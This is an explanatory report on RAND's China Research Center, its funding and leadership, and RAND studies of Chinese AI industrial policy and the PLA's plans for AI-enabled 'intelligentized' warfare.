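# RAND's China Research Center and RAND's work on Chinese AI and intelligentized warfare

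## How the China Research Center was founded and how it differs from the Center for Asia Pacific Policy

The RAND China Research Center, announced in December 2024, studies the politics, economy and technology of the People's Republic of China. It is part of RAND, a nonprofit, nonpartisan research organization in Santa Monica, California, whose seven research divisions cover subjects including health care, schools and air power. Other parts of RAND also write about Chinese artificial intelligence (AI), and they wrote about China long before the center existed.

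### China research at RAND before 2024

Most of that earlier work was about the military. RAND's overview of its unclassified China research from 2000 to 2019 has six headings, and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, appears under nearly all of them. One study in the overview, *The U.S.-China Military Scorecard* (2015), compared the two countries' militaries on ten scorecards at four dates between 1996 and 2017. It concluded that China was not close to matching American strength overall, but did not need to match it to challenge the United States near the Chinese coast. Even the work under the heading on domestic trends is largely about how much money the Chinese economy could supply for defense and what Chinese arms makers could build.

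RAND's customers partly explain this. An army that has to plan for a war over Taiwan has little reason to pay for a study of Chinese family policy. The Arroyo Center, which does RAND's research for the US Army, started a series of volumes collecting RAND's older studies. The first, *Select RAND Research on China* (RAND, 2021), noted that each analysis had answered a request from a senior military or civilian leader who faced a major decision.

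The Center for Asia Pacific Policy covered Asia as a whole and worked on the less military questions. It existed by the late 1990s. RAND (2005) listed its three research areas as strategic diplomatic relations, political economy and "human capital trends", meaning education, health care and population change. In 2005 William Overholt, who had spent 21 years running research units for investment banks in the region, succeeded Nina Hachigian, who had been director since August 2001. Rafiq Dossani, an economist, was director by August 2017, according to FLAME University's advertisement for a talk by Dossani, *Power of nudges* (2017). Scott Harold, a specialist in East Asian foreign and defense policy, was associate director from 2015 to 2019, according to RAND's staff biography, *Scott W. Harold*.

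One example of the center's work was a study group on China's future, which it ran jointly with the Pacific Council on International Policy, a Los Angeles organization. Business executives, lawyers, journalists and academics from the western states met for eight four-hour sessions to hear specialists and debate. *The Chinese Future*, by Oksenberg, Swaine and Lynch, reported the results some time after the Communist Party congress of September 1997. The group concluded that nobody, including China's leaders, could predict how the country's changes would turn out. China was moving from farming to industry and from a planned economy to a regulated market, a large middle class was forming, and a generation of engineers had replaced the revolutionaries at the top. The group rejected three views current at the time: that China was a new Soviet Union bent on dominating Asia, that it was about to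 collapse as the Soviet Union had, and that economic growth would necessarily make it democratic. Given the uncertainty, it thought the United States should cooperate where it could and insure itself against failure.

The report gives the considered opinion of a well-read group and offers no new data. Companies including ARCO and Toyota's American sales arm paid to have it prepared and distributed. But one of its arguments has held up well. Oksenberg and colleagues argued that Chinese leaders judge foreign policy mainly by its effects at home, and that Americans had repeatedly misjudged China because they misread conditions inside the country. RAND founded the China Research Center on much the same premise more than 25 years later.

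The Center for Asia Pacific Policy had probably closed or gone dormant by 2026. RAND's *Amb. Robert D. Hormats Named Chair of CAPP Advisory Board* (2014) describes it as RAND's "focal point for research on Asia", with its own advisory board. RAND's current roster, *Leadership*, whose board lists were updated in July 2026, includes no board for the Asia center. The center is also missing from the 2026 lists of centers in Global and Emerging Risks, the division that contains the China Research Center. The Asia center could still exist in another division, because the roster names only the heads of those divisions, not their centers.

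### The announcement of December 2024

On December 5, 2024, RAND named Jude Blanchette the first director of the China Research Center. Blanchette had held the Freeman Chair in China Studies at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and had earlier worked in Beijing for the Conference Board, a business research group. Blanchette specializes in the Communist Party rather than the Chinese military, and wrote *China's New Red Guards*, a book about the return of radicalism and of Mao Zedong's reputation in Chinese politics.

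According to RAND's *Jude Blanchette Named Distinguished Tang Chair in China Research* (2024), the new center was to add expertise on how China's leadership governs and makes decisions, and on the country's social, economic, demographic and environmental problems. It was also to cover "nonmilitary aspects of competition", such as diplomacy and investment in science and technology. AI falls under investment in science and technology. The Chinese state invests in technology largely through industrial policy, meaning subsidies, investment funds, government purchasing and similar measures to build up chosen industries. The 2025 RAND paper *Full Stack* covers such measures for AI.

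RAND's *International Chairs* still listed Blanchette as director in August 2026. The associate director is Jennifer Staats, who previously ran the East Asia and Pacific programs at the U.S. Institute of Peace and before that worked at the Pentagon and on the National Security Council staff, according to ORCA's conference biography, *Dr. Jennifer Staats*. The center's 2025 report on fertility also lists Gerard DiPippo and Lydia Grek among the center's leadership and staff.

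The management above them has changed. RAND promoted Jim Mitre, then head of Global and Emerging Risks, to chief research officer in January (RAND, 2026). Matan Chorev, a former deputy head of policy planning at the State Department, took over the division in March (RAND, *Matan Chorev Appointed Vice President and Director*, 2026).

### Fertility, health aid and AI

The center's broad remit includes fertility policy. *Pronatalist Pivot* (Atkinson, Montoya and colleagues, 2025) examines why Chinese policy has failed to raise the birth rate. In 2023, Chinese women were having about one child each on average, below the 2.1 needed to keep a population stable. Researchers fluent in Mandarin read national, provincial and municipal policy documents from 2015 to 2025. The team also reviewed surveys, analyzed social media posts and built a model of how couples decide to have children.

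Atkinson and colleagues found that local governments carry out national policy very unevenly. People online welcomed new measures when Beijing announced them but were gloomy about how they were implemented. The researchers mainly argue that many Chinese already want more children than they have, so child care and affordable housing would do more than campaigns to change people's wishes. They did not measure the effect of any single policy on births. Their evidence that the policies failed is that fertility kept falling while the policies were in force, but it might have fallen faster without them.

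One of the report's seven key findings is about AI. China is turning to AI and other new technology to cope with an aging population, but Atkinson and colleagues expect regional differences in population and resources to limit how much it can help.

RAND's work on Chinese health aid in Africa is even further from AI. Jennifer Bouey, who holds a RAND chair in China policy, described a RAND report on the subject in the U.S.-China Nexus Podcast's *Reflecting on China’s Global Health Engagement in Africa* (2026). China sent its first medical team to Algeria in 1963 and has carried out more than 2,000 health projects across the continent since 2000. Bouey said health projects make up 15 to 20 percent of Chinese government-funded projects there but less than 1 percent of the money, though costs are often hard to find. She did case studies in Sierra Leone, which has received 25 Chinese medical teams,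 and Kenya, which has never had one but buys Chinese hospitals and equipment. She cautioned that two countries cannot represent all of Africa. Her chair is in the same division as the China Research Center, but it is unclear from the interview which unit produced the report, so it may not be the center's work.

### The Tang family's gifts

Tang family money links the Center for Asia Pacific Policy and the newer China Research Center. Cyrus Tang, who ran the manufacturing and distribution company Tang Industries until 2018, sat on the Center for Asia Pacific Policy's advisory board from 1999 to 2002. Michael Tang, now the company's vice chairman, later joined that board and today sits on the advisory board of Global and Emerging Risks. RAND's *Tang Chair in China Policy Studies* gives these dates.

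The name Tang is attached to an institute and two professorship-like chairs at RAND, which are easy to mix up:

- The Tang Institute for U.S.-China Relations pays for research on matters such as trade, investment and intellectual property, and supports RAND's Chinese-language website, which opened in 2012. Readers have downloaded more than 250,000 translated reports from the site, according to RAND's *Tang Institute for U.S.-China Relations*. The studies it has funded range from elderly care under China's health insurance reforms to Chinese strategic deterrence.
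- The Tang Chair in China Policy Studies came from a $3 million gift by the Cyrus and Michael Tang Foundation. RAND recruited for it in 2019 and chose Bouey, who works mainly on education and health.
- The Tang Chair in China Research belongs to Blanchette, and whoever holds it leads the China Research Center. RAND gave no sum for it in the 2024 announcement.

Michael Tang also helped pay for the fertility report, along with other donors and RAND's operating income. The report includes RAND's standard statement that donors have no influence over findings or recommendations, but the statement does not cover the choice of subject. RAND wrote in 2014 that many programs at the Center for Asia Pacific Policy depended on gifts from board members, who also helped "set research priorities". Nothing comparable is on record for the China Research Center, and Atkinson and colleagues describe their study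 as independently initiated within it.

### The two centers side by side

| | Center for Asia Pacific Policy | China Research Center |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Asia and its relations with the United States | China |
| Subject | Diplomacy, political economy, education, health and population | Chinese politics and decisionmaking, domestic problems, nonmilitary competition |
| Leadership | Hachigian (2001), Overholt (2005), Dossani (by 2017); no director in RAND's 2026 lists | Blanchette since December 2024, with Staats as associate director |
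| Funding | Gifts from advisory board members; company sponsors for the China study group | For the fertility report: Michael Tang, other donors and RAND's operating income |
| AI output | A project on AI in home care for the elderly in Taiwan | AI as part of technology investment; a finding on AI and aging in the fertility report |

The two centers' subjects overlap more than their names suggest. For example, a study of Chinese birth rates would have fit the Asia center's 2005 program. In 2024 RAND added a staff that works only on China and an explicit interest in how the Communist Party makes decisions. The Asia center left little work on AI. The Taiwan project appears alongside work on smart cities in China in Asia Experts Forum's biography of Dossani, *Rafiq Dossani on the Indian Telecommunications Market*.

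### Who else at RAND writes about Chinese AI

The China Research Center's remit excludes the military, and RAND's work on the PLA and AI comes from other parts of the organization. One is the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI, which is in the same division and led by Joel Predd. It studies what artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, would mean for national security. It produced the March 2026 paper on the PLA's plans for AI. The division also includes the Center on AI, Security, and Technology, led by Sella Nevo; the Center for Analysis of U.S. Grand Strategy; and a forecasting initiative.

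The largest unit outside the division is the National Security Research Division, which works for the US defense secretary's office, the intelligence community, the State Department, allied governments and foundations. Anu Narayanan became director of the National Security Research Division in May (RAND, 2026). Separate divisions serve the Army and the Air Force.

RAND publishes a donor list for its Global and Emerging Risks division. The list includes Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures, Founders Pledge, Longview, the investor Jaan Tallinn, the Pew Charitable Trusts and Michael Tang. Several of them are prominent funders of work on catastrophic risks from AI, which is relevant context for the division's papers on that subject. The list does not match donors to centers, so it does not show who funds the Center for the Geopolitics of AGI.

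A reader can find which unit produced a paper on the page near the front headed "About This Research Report", or "About This Paper" in shorter publications. In the fertility report, that page lists the division, then the China Research Center, then the funding source. RAND's web page for a publication also has a line that begins "Research conducted by".

Other clues to which center produced a report are misleading. RAND's newsletters used the phrase "a new RAND report" for both the first study in its China demographics series and the study behind *How to Stabilize the U.S.-China Rivalry* (2025), which RAND later withdrew. RAND's *East Asia* topic page puts all 2,180 results in one list. Authors' names are also unreliable, because none of the fertility report's seven authors is among the four people it thanks as the China Research Center's leadership and staff.

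## Studies of Chinese AI industrial policy, 2025 and 2026

In June 2025, about six months after RAND announced the China Research Center, Chan, Smith and three colleagues (2025) published *Full Stack*, a paper on what the Chinese state is doing to support its AI industry and whether it will work. A year later, *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026) described the much larger system of industrial policy to which those measures belong. Both studies come from the China Research Center. The 2026 report credits the center in its opening pages, and Chan (2025) called the earlier paper a product of the center in a newsletter, *China's AI industrial policy*. Gerard DiPippo worked on both studies.

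### What *Full Stack* argues

The "stack" is the set of layers an AI industry needs, from chips, energy and data centers to models and applications. Beijing wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030 and supports every layer. Chan and colleagues expect this support to speed up China's already rapid progress, but they credit private technology firms with most of the growth so far. The state makes those firms more competitive, mainly by supporting research, talent and applications and by subsidizing compute, the processing power used to train and run models.

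Chan and colleagues also see waste, such as the inefficient allocation of AI chips among companies. In their view, more money cannot easily overcome the US-led export controls on AI chips and the machines for making them. These controls leave Chinese developers short of compute, so they have to choose between improving their models now and preparing for further sanctions. The researchers conclude that China will likely remain "at least a close second" to the United States.

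That forecast is hard to disprove because it has no date and no measure of distance, and "at least" allows for China taking the lead. The claims about where state support helps and where it fails are easier to check.

### Support at each layer

Chips get the most state money. In 2014 the central government set up the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, to bring together separate chip programs. ChinaTalk's *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* puts the fund's first round at 138.7 billion yuan, its second, in 2019, at 204 billion yuan, and its third, in 2024, at 344 billion yuan. The first round backed the chip manufacturer SMIC, the memory maker YMTC, and suppliers of equipment and materials. Chip and software firms also get multiyear tax holidays.

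The Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS), a Berlin think tank, examined the same layers in *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* (July 2025) and found that the government treats each one quite differently. Beijing leaves the software frameworks used to build models to the big technology companies. Models and applications benefit from a favorable environment but get less direct state support. Beijing's ambitions therefore cover the "full stack" more evenly than its spending does. Despite heavy spending on chips, MERICS judged that Chinese AI chips still performed worse than those of the American company Nvidia.

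China's main project for energy and data centers is a National Integrated Computing Network, which uses renewable power in the western provinces to add computing capacity. A related program, East Data, West Computing, offers favorable power and land terms to data centers that build there. Chan noted that some of the data centers were poorly built and that Chinese capacity remained far behind American capacity. According to DiPippo and colleagues, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have also cut electricity costs for data centers that use Chinese AI chips, because those chips need more power. The discount in effect subsidizes the chipmakers.

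Local governments can help small firms with compute more directly. *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025), from the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) in Philadelphia, lists compute vouchers and model subsidies among the incentives that provinces and cities offer. A voucher pays part of a firm's computing bill, so a start-up can rent time on chips it could not afford to buy.

At the model layer, local governments have formed laboratories such as the Shanghai AI Lab, which do basic research, help write industry standards and train researchers. Officials and companies also favor open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt, to win users from American platforms. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) examines this competition for users.

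State support can help in three areas, according to RAND's July 2025 newsletter: talent, energy, and a chip supply chain that can withstand sanctions. For example, DiPippo and colleagues report that Shenzhen's Peacock Plan pays top recruits a one-time allowance of 1.6 million to 3 million yuan, and that a national fund offers foreign-trained researchers 1 million to 3 million yuan over three years to return home. These programs cover science and technology generally, so they are weak evidence of how many people the AI field gains.

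Beijing's plans are broadest for AI applications. The AI Plus initiative, first outlined in the government's 2024 work report, is meant to put AI into every sector of the economy. Chan said policymakers care most about "hard tech" uses such as robotics and industrial automation. The state also subsidizes buyers through its consumer goods trade-in program, which has 250 billion yuan for 2026 and now covers some AI-enabled products.

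### From the Big Fund to DeepSeek

The national AI fund shows how money travels from a central plan to a company:

1. Beijing made chip self-sufficiency a national priority and in 2024 gave the Big Fund its third round, with registered capital of 344 billion yuan.
2. In early 2025 that round supplied 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) to start the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, according to The Asset's *China, US strategies on AI sovereignty starkly different*.
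3. The AI fund invests by buying shares, as The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025) explained. A company gets cash that it does not have to repay, and the state becomes a part owner.
4. By June 2026 the fund was reportedly finalizing talks to invest in DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model had drawn worldwide attention in early 2025. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty* (2026) described this as DeepSeek's first outside funding.

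DeepSeek became famous before the AI fund offered it anything, which fits the view that private firms drive the growth. The timing also shows why the policy's effect is hard to measure. DiPippo and colleagues point out that Beijing often adds support to sectors that are already doing well, so a successful company with state backing may owe little to the state.

Company spending on AI is also much larger than the fund. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) reported an estimate that China's large technology companies and three big telecom operators would invest 490 billion yuan in AI in 2025, about eight times the AI fund's entire starting capital. The telecom operators are state-owned, so the figure overstates private investment.

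Local governments run many more funds of this kind, known as guidance funds. The state provides the initial capital and sets priorities, and professional managers choose the investments. China had more than 2,100 guidance funds by 2024. ChinaTalk reported that nearly a quarter of guidance fund capital from 2000 to 2023 went to AI-related firms.

DiPippo and colleagues found serious faults in the local funds. Many must invest within their own city or province, even if the best companies are elsewhere. They typically run for six or seven years, while many advanced technology firms need 12 to 15. More than half used contracts that made start-ups buy back their shares if they missed revenue or stock-listing targets, which made the investment more like a loan. DiPippo and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Wei, Ang and Jia, which found that only 26 percent of 1,849 guidance funds had reached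 their target size by 2021. The Big Fund's first round did much better. It reportedly returned 125 percent on its investments in listed firms from 2014 to 2019, though corruption investigations into its managers followed in 2022.

At a conference on cities in July 2025, Xi Jinping complained about duplication too. He named AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles as the projects everyone proposes, and asked, "Should every province in the country be doing so?"

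### Whether Beijing is racing to AGI

Chan's most disputed claim is that Chinese policymakers are not focused on winning a race to AGI. In Chan's view, they want a resilient industry that raises productivity in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices. Chan noted that some companies, including DeepSeek, do pursue AGI. Chan (2026), by then at the Brookings Institution, repeated the claim about policymakers in testimony to a House committee in April.

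The evidence is mainly government plans and spending, and later documents fit the claim well. *From “Digital Foundations” to “AI Everywhere”* (Kong and Li, 2026), a brief from the National University of Singapore, found that the Communist Party's recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026–2030) adopted AI Plus and treated AI as a general-purpose technology for raising productivity. The final plan, published in March 2026, names ten new industries for priority support, including chips, robots, drones, batteries and large aircraft, but not general-purpose AI models. One of the plan's headline targets is for labor productivity to grow faster than the economy.

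The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research organization, published a direct rebuttal, arguing that calling the policy pragmatic misses how its parts fit together. In its account, Beijing pursues wide use of AI and frontier research together, and each helps the other. Using AI brings in money and political support, while breakthroughs make China less dependent on foreigners and open a path to AGI. The state builds computing centers and funds research, and firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance are supposed to turn the results into products.

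The disagreement is largely about what can be inferred from spending. A data center built to bring AI to factories can also train a frontier model, so a budget for data centers is consistent with either account. Chan's claim is well supported as a description of stated priorities, but weaker as a prediction of what leaders would do if AGI looked close. A state stake in DeepSeek would weaken the claim further, because the government would then own part of a company that is trying to build AGI.

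Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, that since 2017 Chinese policy has alternated between promoting AI and controlling it, depending on how China's leaders saw the country's technological position and economy. If they are right, *Full Stack* was written during a supportive phase, and the success it forecasts could itself lead to tighter rules.

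### The wider system of industrial policy

DiPippo and colleagues sorted Chinese policy under Xi into 18 instruments in five channels: government budgets, finance, land and other inputs, the Party's relations with companies, and activity abroad. They used Chinese policy documents, official statistics, company accounts and a workshop with outside experts.

To see how priorities had changed, they searched Chinese academic journals for phrases linked to 13 policy goals and compared how often each appeared in 2015 and 2025. Mentions of self-reliance rose the most, followed by technology leadership, and employment and wages came last. Academic writing in China often follows official language, so these counts are a reasonable guide to what officials emphasize, though the researchers caution that they do not track funding.

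To measure financial support, the study added up the subsidies that 5,377 listed nonfinancial firms disclosed and estimated tax breaks by comparing each firm's actual tax rate with the standard 25 percent. For example, a certified high-technology firm that pays 15 percent on a profit of 100 million yuan gets a tax break of 10 million yuan.

| Form of support | Peak | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
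| Direct subsidies to listed firms | About 240 billion yuan (2022) | About 182 billion yuan (2025) |
| Tax breaks for listed firms | About 367 billion yuan (2022) | About 308 billion yuan (2025) |
| Government procurement | 4.1 percent of GDP (2016) | 2.5 percent of GDP (2024) |

Listed firms produce only about 9 percent of China's value added, so the trend is more informative than the totals. DiPippo and two coauthors at another think tank had earlier estimated China's total industrial policy spending at 1.7 percent or more of GDP in 2019, compared with 0.39 percent in the United States. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated about 4 percent for 2023. Their figure is higher mainly because they put a value on cheap loans and land and assumed that unlisted firms get support at the same rate as listed ones.

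Local governments have less to spend because their income from land sales collapsed with the property market. Beijing now relies more on mandates that cost it little. In September 2025, for instance, the State Council, China's cabinet, issued rules that give Chinese goods a 20 percent price advantage in bids for government contracts. Such rules shift the cost of industrial policy to whoever has to comply, and the cost is highest where Chinese products are worst. DiPippo and colleagues list advanced chips among those products. Although subsidies are falling, Rhodium Group's *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy*, published in May 2026, found that state intervention now reaches almost every major sector.

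DiPippo and colleagues judge that China's industrial policy system has contributed to the country's technological rise, especially in industries such as batteries and solar panels, where producing more makes each unit cheaper. But they also cite the IMF economists' estimate that misdirected support has lowered productivity by about 1.2 percent and GDP by up to 2 percent. They did not try to measure how well the whole system works. None of this evidence measures the effect on AI separately, so the forecast in *Full Stack* that policy will speed up Chinese AI remains a judgment.

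### Why the surplus causes friction abroad

Industrial policy lowers costs and adds factory capacity but does not create enough customers. Chinese demand is weak because of the property slump and slow income growth, and households are spending a growing share of their money on services. Factories therefore have to sell more abroad.

China's trade surplus in manufactured goods is about 10 percent of its GDP, similar to the surpluses of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. But China's economy is larger than those four combined, so other countries have to absorb far more goods. Low inflation has also made Chinese exports cheaper, with the inflation-adjusted exchange rate falling by roughly 13 percent from 2022 to 2025. Poorer countries cannot absorb the extra goods, because advanced economies account for about 74 percent of GDP outside China. DiPippo and colleagues expect more tariffs and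 more industrial policy in response. The United States opened an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity in China and other economies in March 2026.

Chinese officials told the IMF that their exports succeed mainly because of large-scale production, integrated supply chains and educated workers, and that industrial policy and the exchange rate play a "secondary role". DiPippo and colleagues reply that these causes reinforce each other, since policy expands capacity and a weaker currency helps sell the extra output.

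*Full Stack* describes Chinese planners' hope that AI will make factories more productive, but higher productivity could increase the surplus unless people in China also buy more.

### The China AI Exports Database

RAND had studied one kind of Chinese AI export before the center existed. *China's AI Exports* (2023) describes a database that RAND researchers built with AidData, a research lab at William & Mary in Virginia. Jennifer Bouey and Rafiq Dossani were among the RAND authors (AidData 2023). It is unclear which RAND unit was responsible.

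AidData's *China's AI Exports Database (CAIED)* (2023) lists 155 projects in 65 low- and middle-income countries from 2000 to 2017. Each had financing from a Chinese state institution and either used AI or provided infrastructure for it. The database excludes ordinary commercial sales, and its data end five years before ChatGPT's release. It is useful for tracing how the state helped Chinese technology companies enter poorer countries, but it cannot show how widely people abroad use Chinese models today.

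### Chips and compute since *Full Stack*

The claim that export controls limit Chinese compute has held up. Lennart Heim, who led work on compute at a different RAND center, had made a similar argument in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* in April 2025. He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, while the United States kept far more chips and better ones. The prediction about models now looks too generous to China. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Brookings' edited version of the April 2026 testimony, Chan wrote that American models were clearly ahead in overall performance.

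Chan also compared spending by Chinese and American companies. Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. The four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan added that American data centers were reaching gigawatt scale and using hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

Chinese companies have nevertheless learned to work with limited compute. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), on a large AI conference in Shanghai, called the shortage "a managed condition rather than a crisis". One way to manage it is to connect many weaker chips. Huawei designed its Atlas 950 system to join up to 8,192 of them into a single computer. This is progress toward the resilience that *Full Stack* described, although Chinese labs still want more high-end chips than they can get.

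The 15th Five-Year Plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and other core technologies. Beijing still treats chips as a weak point after more than a decade of investment through the Big Fund.

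## RAND's studies of the Chinese military's plans for AI

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) is RAND's main recent study of AI in the PLA. It covers "intelligentization", the PLA's term for building AI into its weapons, command and logistics. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI produced the study, funded by gifts and RAND's operating income. *Mission Command with Chinese Characteristics?*, published in October 2025, examines how the PLA gives orders. The National Security Research Division presented it as the division's own work in its newsletter, *National Security Up Front* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, Ke and colleagues, 2026). An older report, *People's Liberation Army Operational Concepts* (Burke, Gunness and colleagues, 2020), gives a baseline for both, but it is unclear which unit produced it.

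Edmund Burke co-wrote the 2020 and 2025 reports and gave feedback on the 2026 paper. All three studies also rely heavily on what Chinese officers and military researchers publish, so agreement among the studies is weaker confirmation than it would be if they used separate evidence.

### Mechanization, informatization and intelligentization

In 2020 Xi Jinping described the PLA's modernization as three steps toward a "world-class" military by mid-century. Mechanization means acquiring enough modern ships, aircraft and vehicles to match other major militaries. Informatization means collecting digital data from that equipment and connecting it in networks. The networks produce more data than people can handle, so intelligentization uses AI to manage it, speed up decisions and automate some weapons.

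The steps build on each other but overlap in time. The PLA is still working on informatization while it pursues intelligentization, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

PLA writers explain the value of AI with the kill chain and the OODA loop, two ideas that American officers also use. A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. The OODA loop, named by the US Air Force colonel John Boyd, describes any decision in a fight as four steps: observe, orient, decide, act. A side that completes the loop faster forces its opponent to keep reacting.

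If a patrol drone photographs hundreds of ships in a day and one is a warship, analysts checking every picture by hand might need hours to find it. Image-recognition software could pick it out in seconds, leaving the analysts only that picture to check. The software saves time in the observe and orient steps, but an officer still has to decide what to do.

### The 2020 baseline

When Burke and colleagues wrote, the PLA's official task was to prepare for "informatized local wars". These are limited wars in which each side tries to paralyze the other's network of sensors, commanders and weapons. PLA writers thought the side with better information would win because it could decide faster. Under a concept called target-centric warfare, the PLA would strike the few points an enemy's network depends on, without needing to destroy all its forces.

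The PLA tried out software for this well before the current AI boom. In exercises in 2011 and 2012, commanders used a system that compiled target lists and helped them calculate what each task would require.

AI comes up mainly near the end of the 2020 report, as part of Xi's plans for the period after 2035. Chinese strategists expected the contest between networks to become "algorithm confrontation", in which the side with the better algorithms has the advantage. Most imagined AI as a "digital staff officer" that would gather intelligence, work out what the enemy intended and monitor operations, but not replace commanders. By 2024, officers were writing about AI in the PLA's newspaper every month.

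Burke and colleagues also noticed a conflict over who should make decisions. Target-centric warfare was meant to speed up decisions at lower levels, but senior leaders could use the same tools to keep control of commanders they did not trust. The 2025 report examines that conflict in detail.

### Mission command and Party control

Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues found that the PLA expects new technology and large amounts of battlefield data to put growing demands on human decisionmakers. Some PLA researchers see the answer in mission command, in which a superior sets the goal of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to reach it. A ship's captain who does not have to wait for headquarters can act sooner, and can keep fighting if the enemy cuts communications.

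But delegation conflicts with the Communist Party's control of the military. The PLA belongs to the Party rather than the state, and political officers share command with regular officers at every level, as Defense News' *China's military may discard its rigid command structure, report warns* (2025) explained. The regime relies on the military to stay in power, but the military is also the only force that could overthrow it.

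Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga told Defense News that there was "ample evidence" of Chinese strategists calling for mission command, and that some units were trying it in exercises. It is unclear how widely it has spread, but it is most likely to be found in special operations forces and on warships in distant waters. Christian Wirth of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs writes in *The Transformation of the Chinese People's Liberation Army into a 'World-class Military'* (Wirth, 2025) that Chinese doctrine already prescribes mission command, and that the obstacles are Xi's concentration of power in his own hands and his insistence on strict Party discipline.

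Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues describe three possible outcomes:

- Beijing fully adopts mission command. The PLA would decide faster and adapt better, which might make Chinese leaders more willing to use force. The traditional American tactic of crippling an enemy's command system would work less well.
- Senior leaders support the idea, but mid-level commanders do not trust their subordinates. Some units would perform well and others would exceed their authority. Senior commanders would more often bypass the levels between them and the front, a practice called "skip-echelon command". The United States could face more unexpected crises.
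- The PLA keeps centralized command. Its decisions would be slower and less flexible, and its troops might be less willing to fight. The United States would face a PLA that performs about as it does now, or worse.

The researchers expect adoption to be uneven and incomplete, which is closest to the second outcome. Full adoption would make the PLA more dangerous in a war, but partial adoption could make a war more likely to start by accident. Even full adoption would not end the friction between political and military officers or the PLA's habit of micromanagement, so some frontline units might have little real autonomy.

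The change could have a "dramatic effect on the course of a future U.S.-China conflict", according to the report, which RAND quoted in its November 2025 newsletter. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and colleagues advise the Pentagon to prepare plans that would work against all three versions of the PLA and to keep crisis channels to Chinese commanders open. They also want allies to consider what the PLA could learn about command by holding joint exercises with them.

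Other RAND researchers have been more doubtful that the PLA can delegate at all. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Not 10 Feet Tall* summarized two RAND reports from January 2025. In one, Mark Cozad and Jennie Wenger found that the PLA struggled to recruit graduates of China's best universities. In the other, Timothy Heath argued that fighting a war is not the PLA's main purpose.

AI could lead the PLA to centralize command or to delegate more of it. If software helps headquarters handle the flood of data, the Party has less reason to trust junior officers with decisions. But centralized command only works while headquarters can communicate with its units, and an enemy would try to cut those links. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette et al., 2026) recommends that the United States use AI in ways that take advantage of mission command.

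### What PLA authors want AI to do

Wang and colleagues reviewed more than 100 articles from 16 academic journals and from news outlets such as *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper. The review covered January 2024 to July 2025. Some of the journals are published by PLA institutions, and the rest are Chinese AI or defense journals in which PLA researchers often publish.

*PLA Daily* ran one or two articles a month on using AI to strengthen kill chains. In one, two authors from an air defense brigade proposed that commanders issue a list of targets without choosing the weapons in advance. Software would compare the available weapons and assign the tasks, much as a ride-hailing app matches passengers with cars.

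The academic research falls into four areas:

- Adding AI to each step of the kill chain, from detecting and identifying objects to advising commanders. For predicting an opponent's intentions, the only example is an article from 2022, before the review period.
- Combining information from land, sea, air, space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. Intelligence systems for different domains often work in isolation, so commanders lack a complete picture.
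- Multiagent collaboration, in which AI-controlled machines share information and coordinate their actions. Most of this work is about drone swarms. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology expect unmanned systems to become as numerous as crewed ones and eventually to do most of the fighting.
- Moving and processing data. The other three areas depend on good communications, and the amount of research on them suggests that the PLA still has problems there.

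If all four succeeded, the PLA might be able to act before an opponent could respond. Wang and colleagues suggest that rivals could speed up their own decisions or learn to deceive Chinese sensors and software. Large numbers of cheap drones might also become a better investment than a few expensive weapons, which would favor China, the world's leading drone maker.

PLA researchers also want to use AI in logistics, because fast operations fail if supplies arrive late. Local units of the army, navy and air force have reported using AI to manage warehouses. Proposals include self-driving supply vehicles and software that predicts when equipment will break down. One article describes humanoid robots that would repair equipment in the field with portable 3D printers, though its authors admit that power supply, movement and reliability are still unsolved problems.

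Civilian industry could help, since the AI Plus program is already bringing AI into Chinese factories and warehouses. Robots might also make up for the PLA's lack of a professional maintenance force. Still, the journals contain far more studies of AI in weapons than in logistics, and Wang and colleagues ask whether logistics will lag behind again.

### Problems that PLA authors admit

PLA authors do not expect AI to eliminate confusion in war. Two of them wrote that it might "change the nature of the fog of war" rather than remove it.

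Real-world data are scarce, especially on underwater conditions and complex air combat. China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979, so it has little combat experience. Researchers propose collecting more data, generating artificial data and designing algorithms that need fewer examples. Wang and colleagues suggest watching Chinese exercises for progress, because they are one of the few ways the PLA can get realistic data without fighting.

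Officers also know too little about AI. The PLA has long complained of "five incapables", tasks its officers struggle with, such as judging a situation independently or handling the unexpected. They now also have to ask an AI system the right questions and recognize its limits. Proposed remedies include standard courses, collections of teaching cases and temporary postings to civilian projects that use AI.

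AI also gives an enemy more to attack. PLA authors worry about backdoors in software and strikes on the computing centers and power plants that AI depends on. An enemy might also feed Chinese systems false signals, maps or videos.

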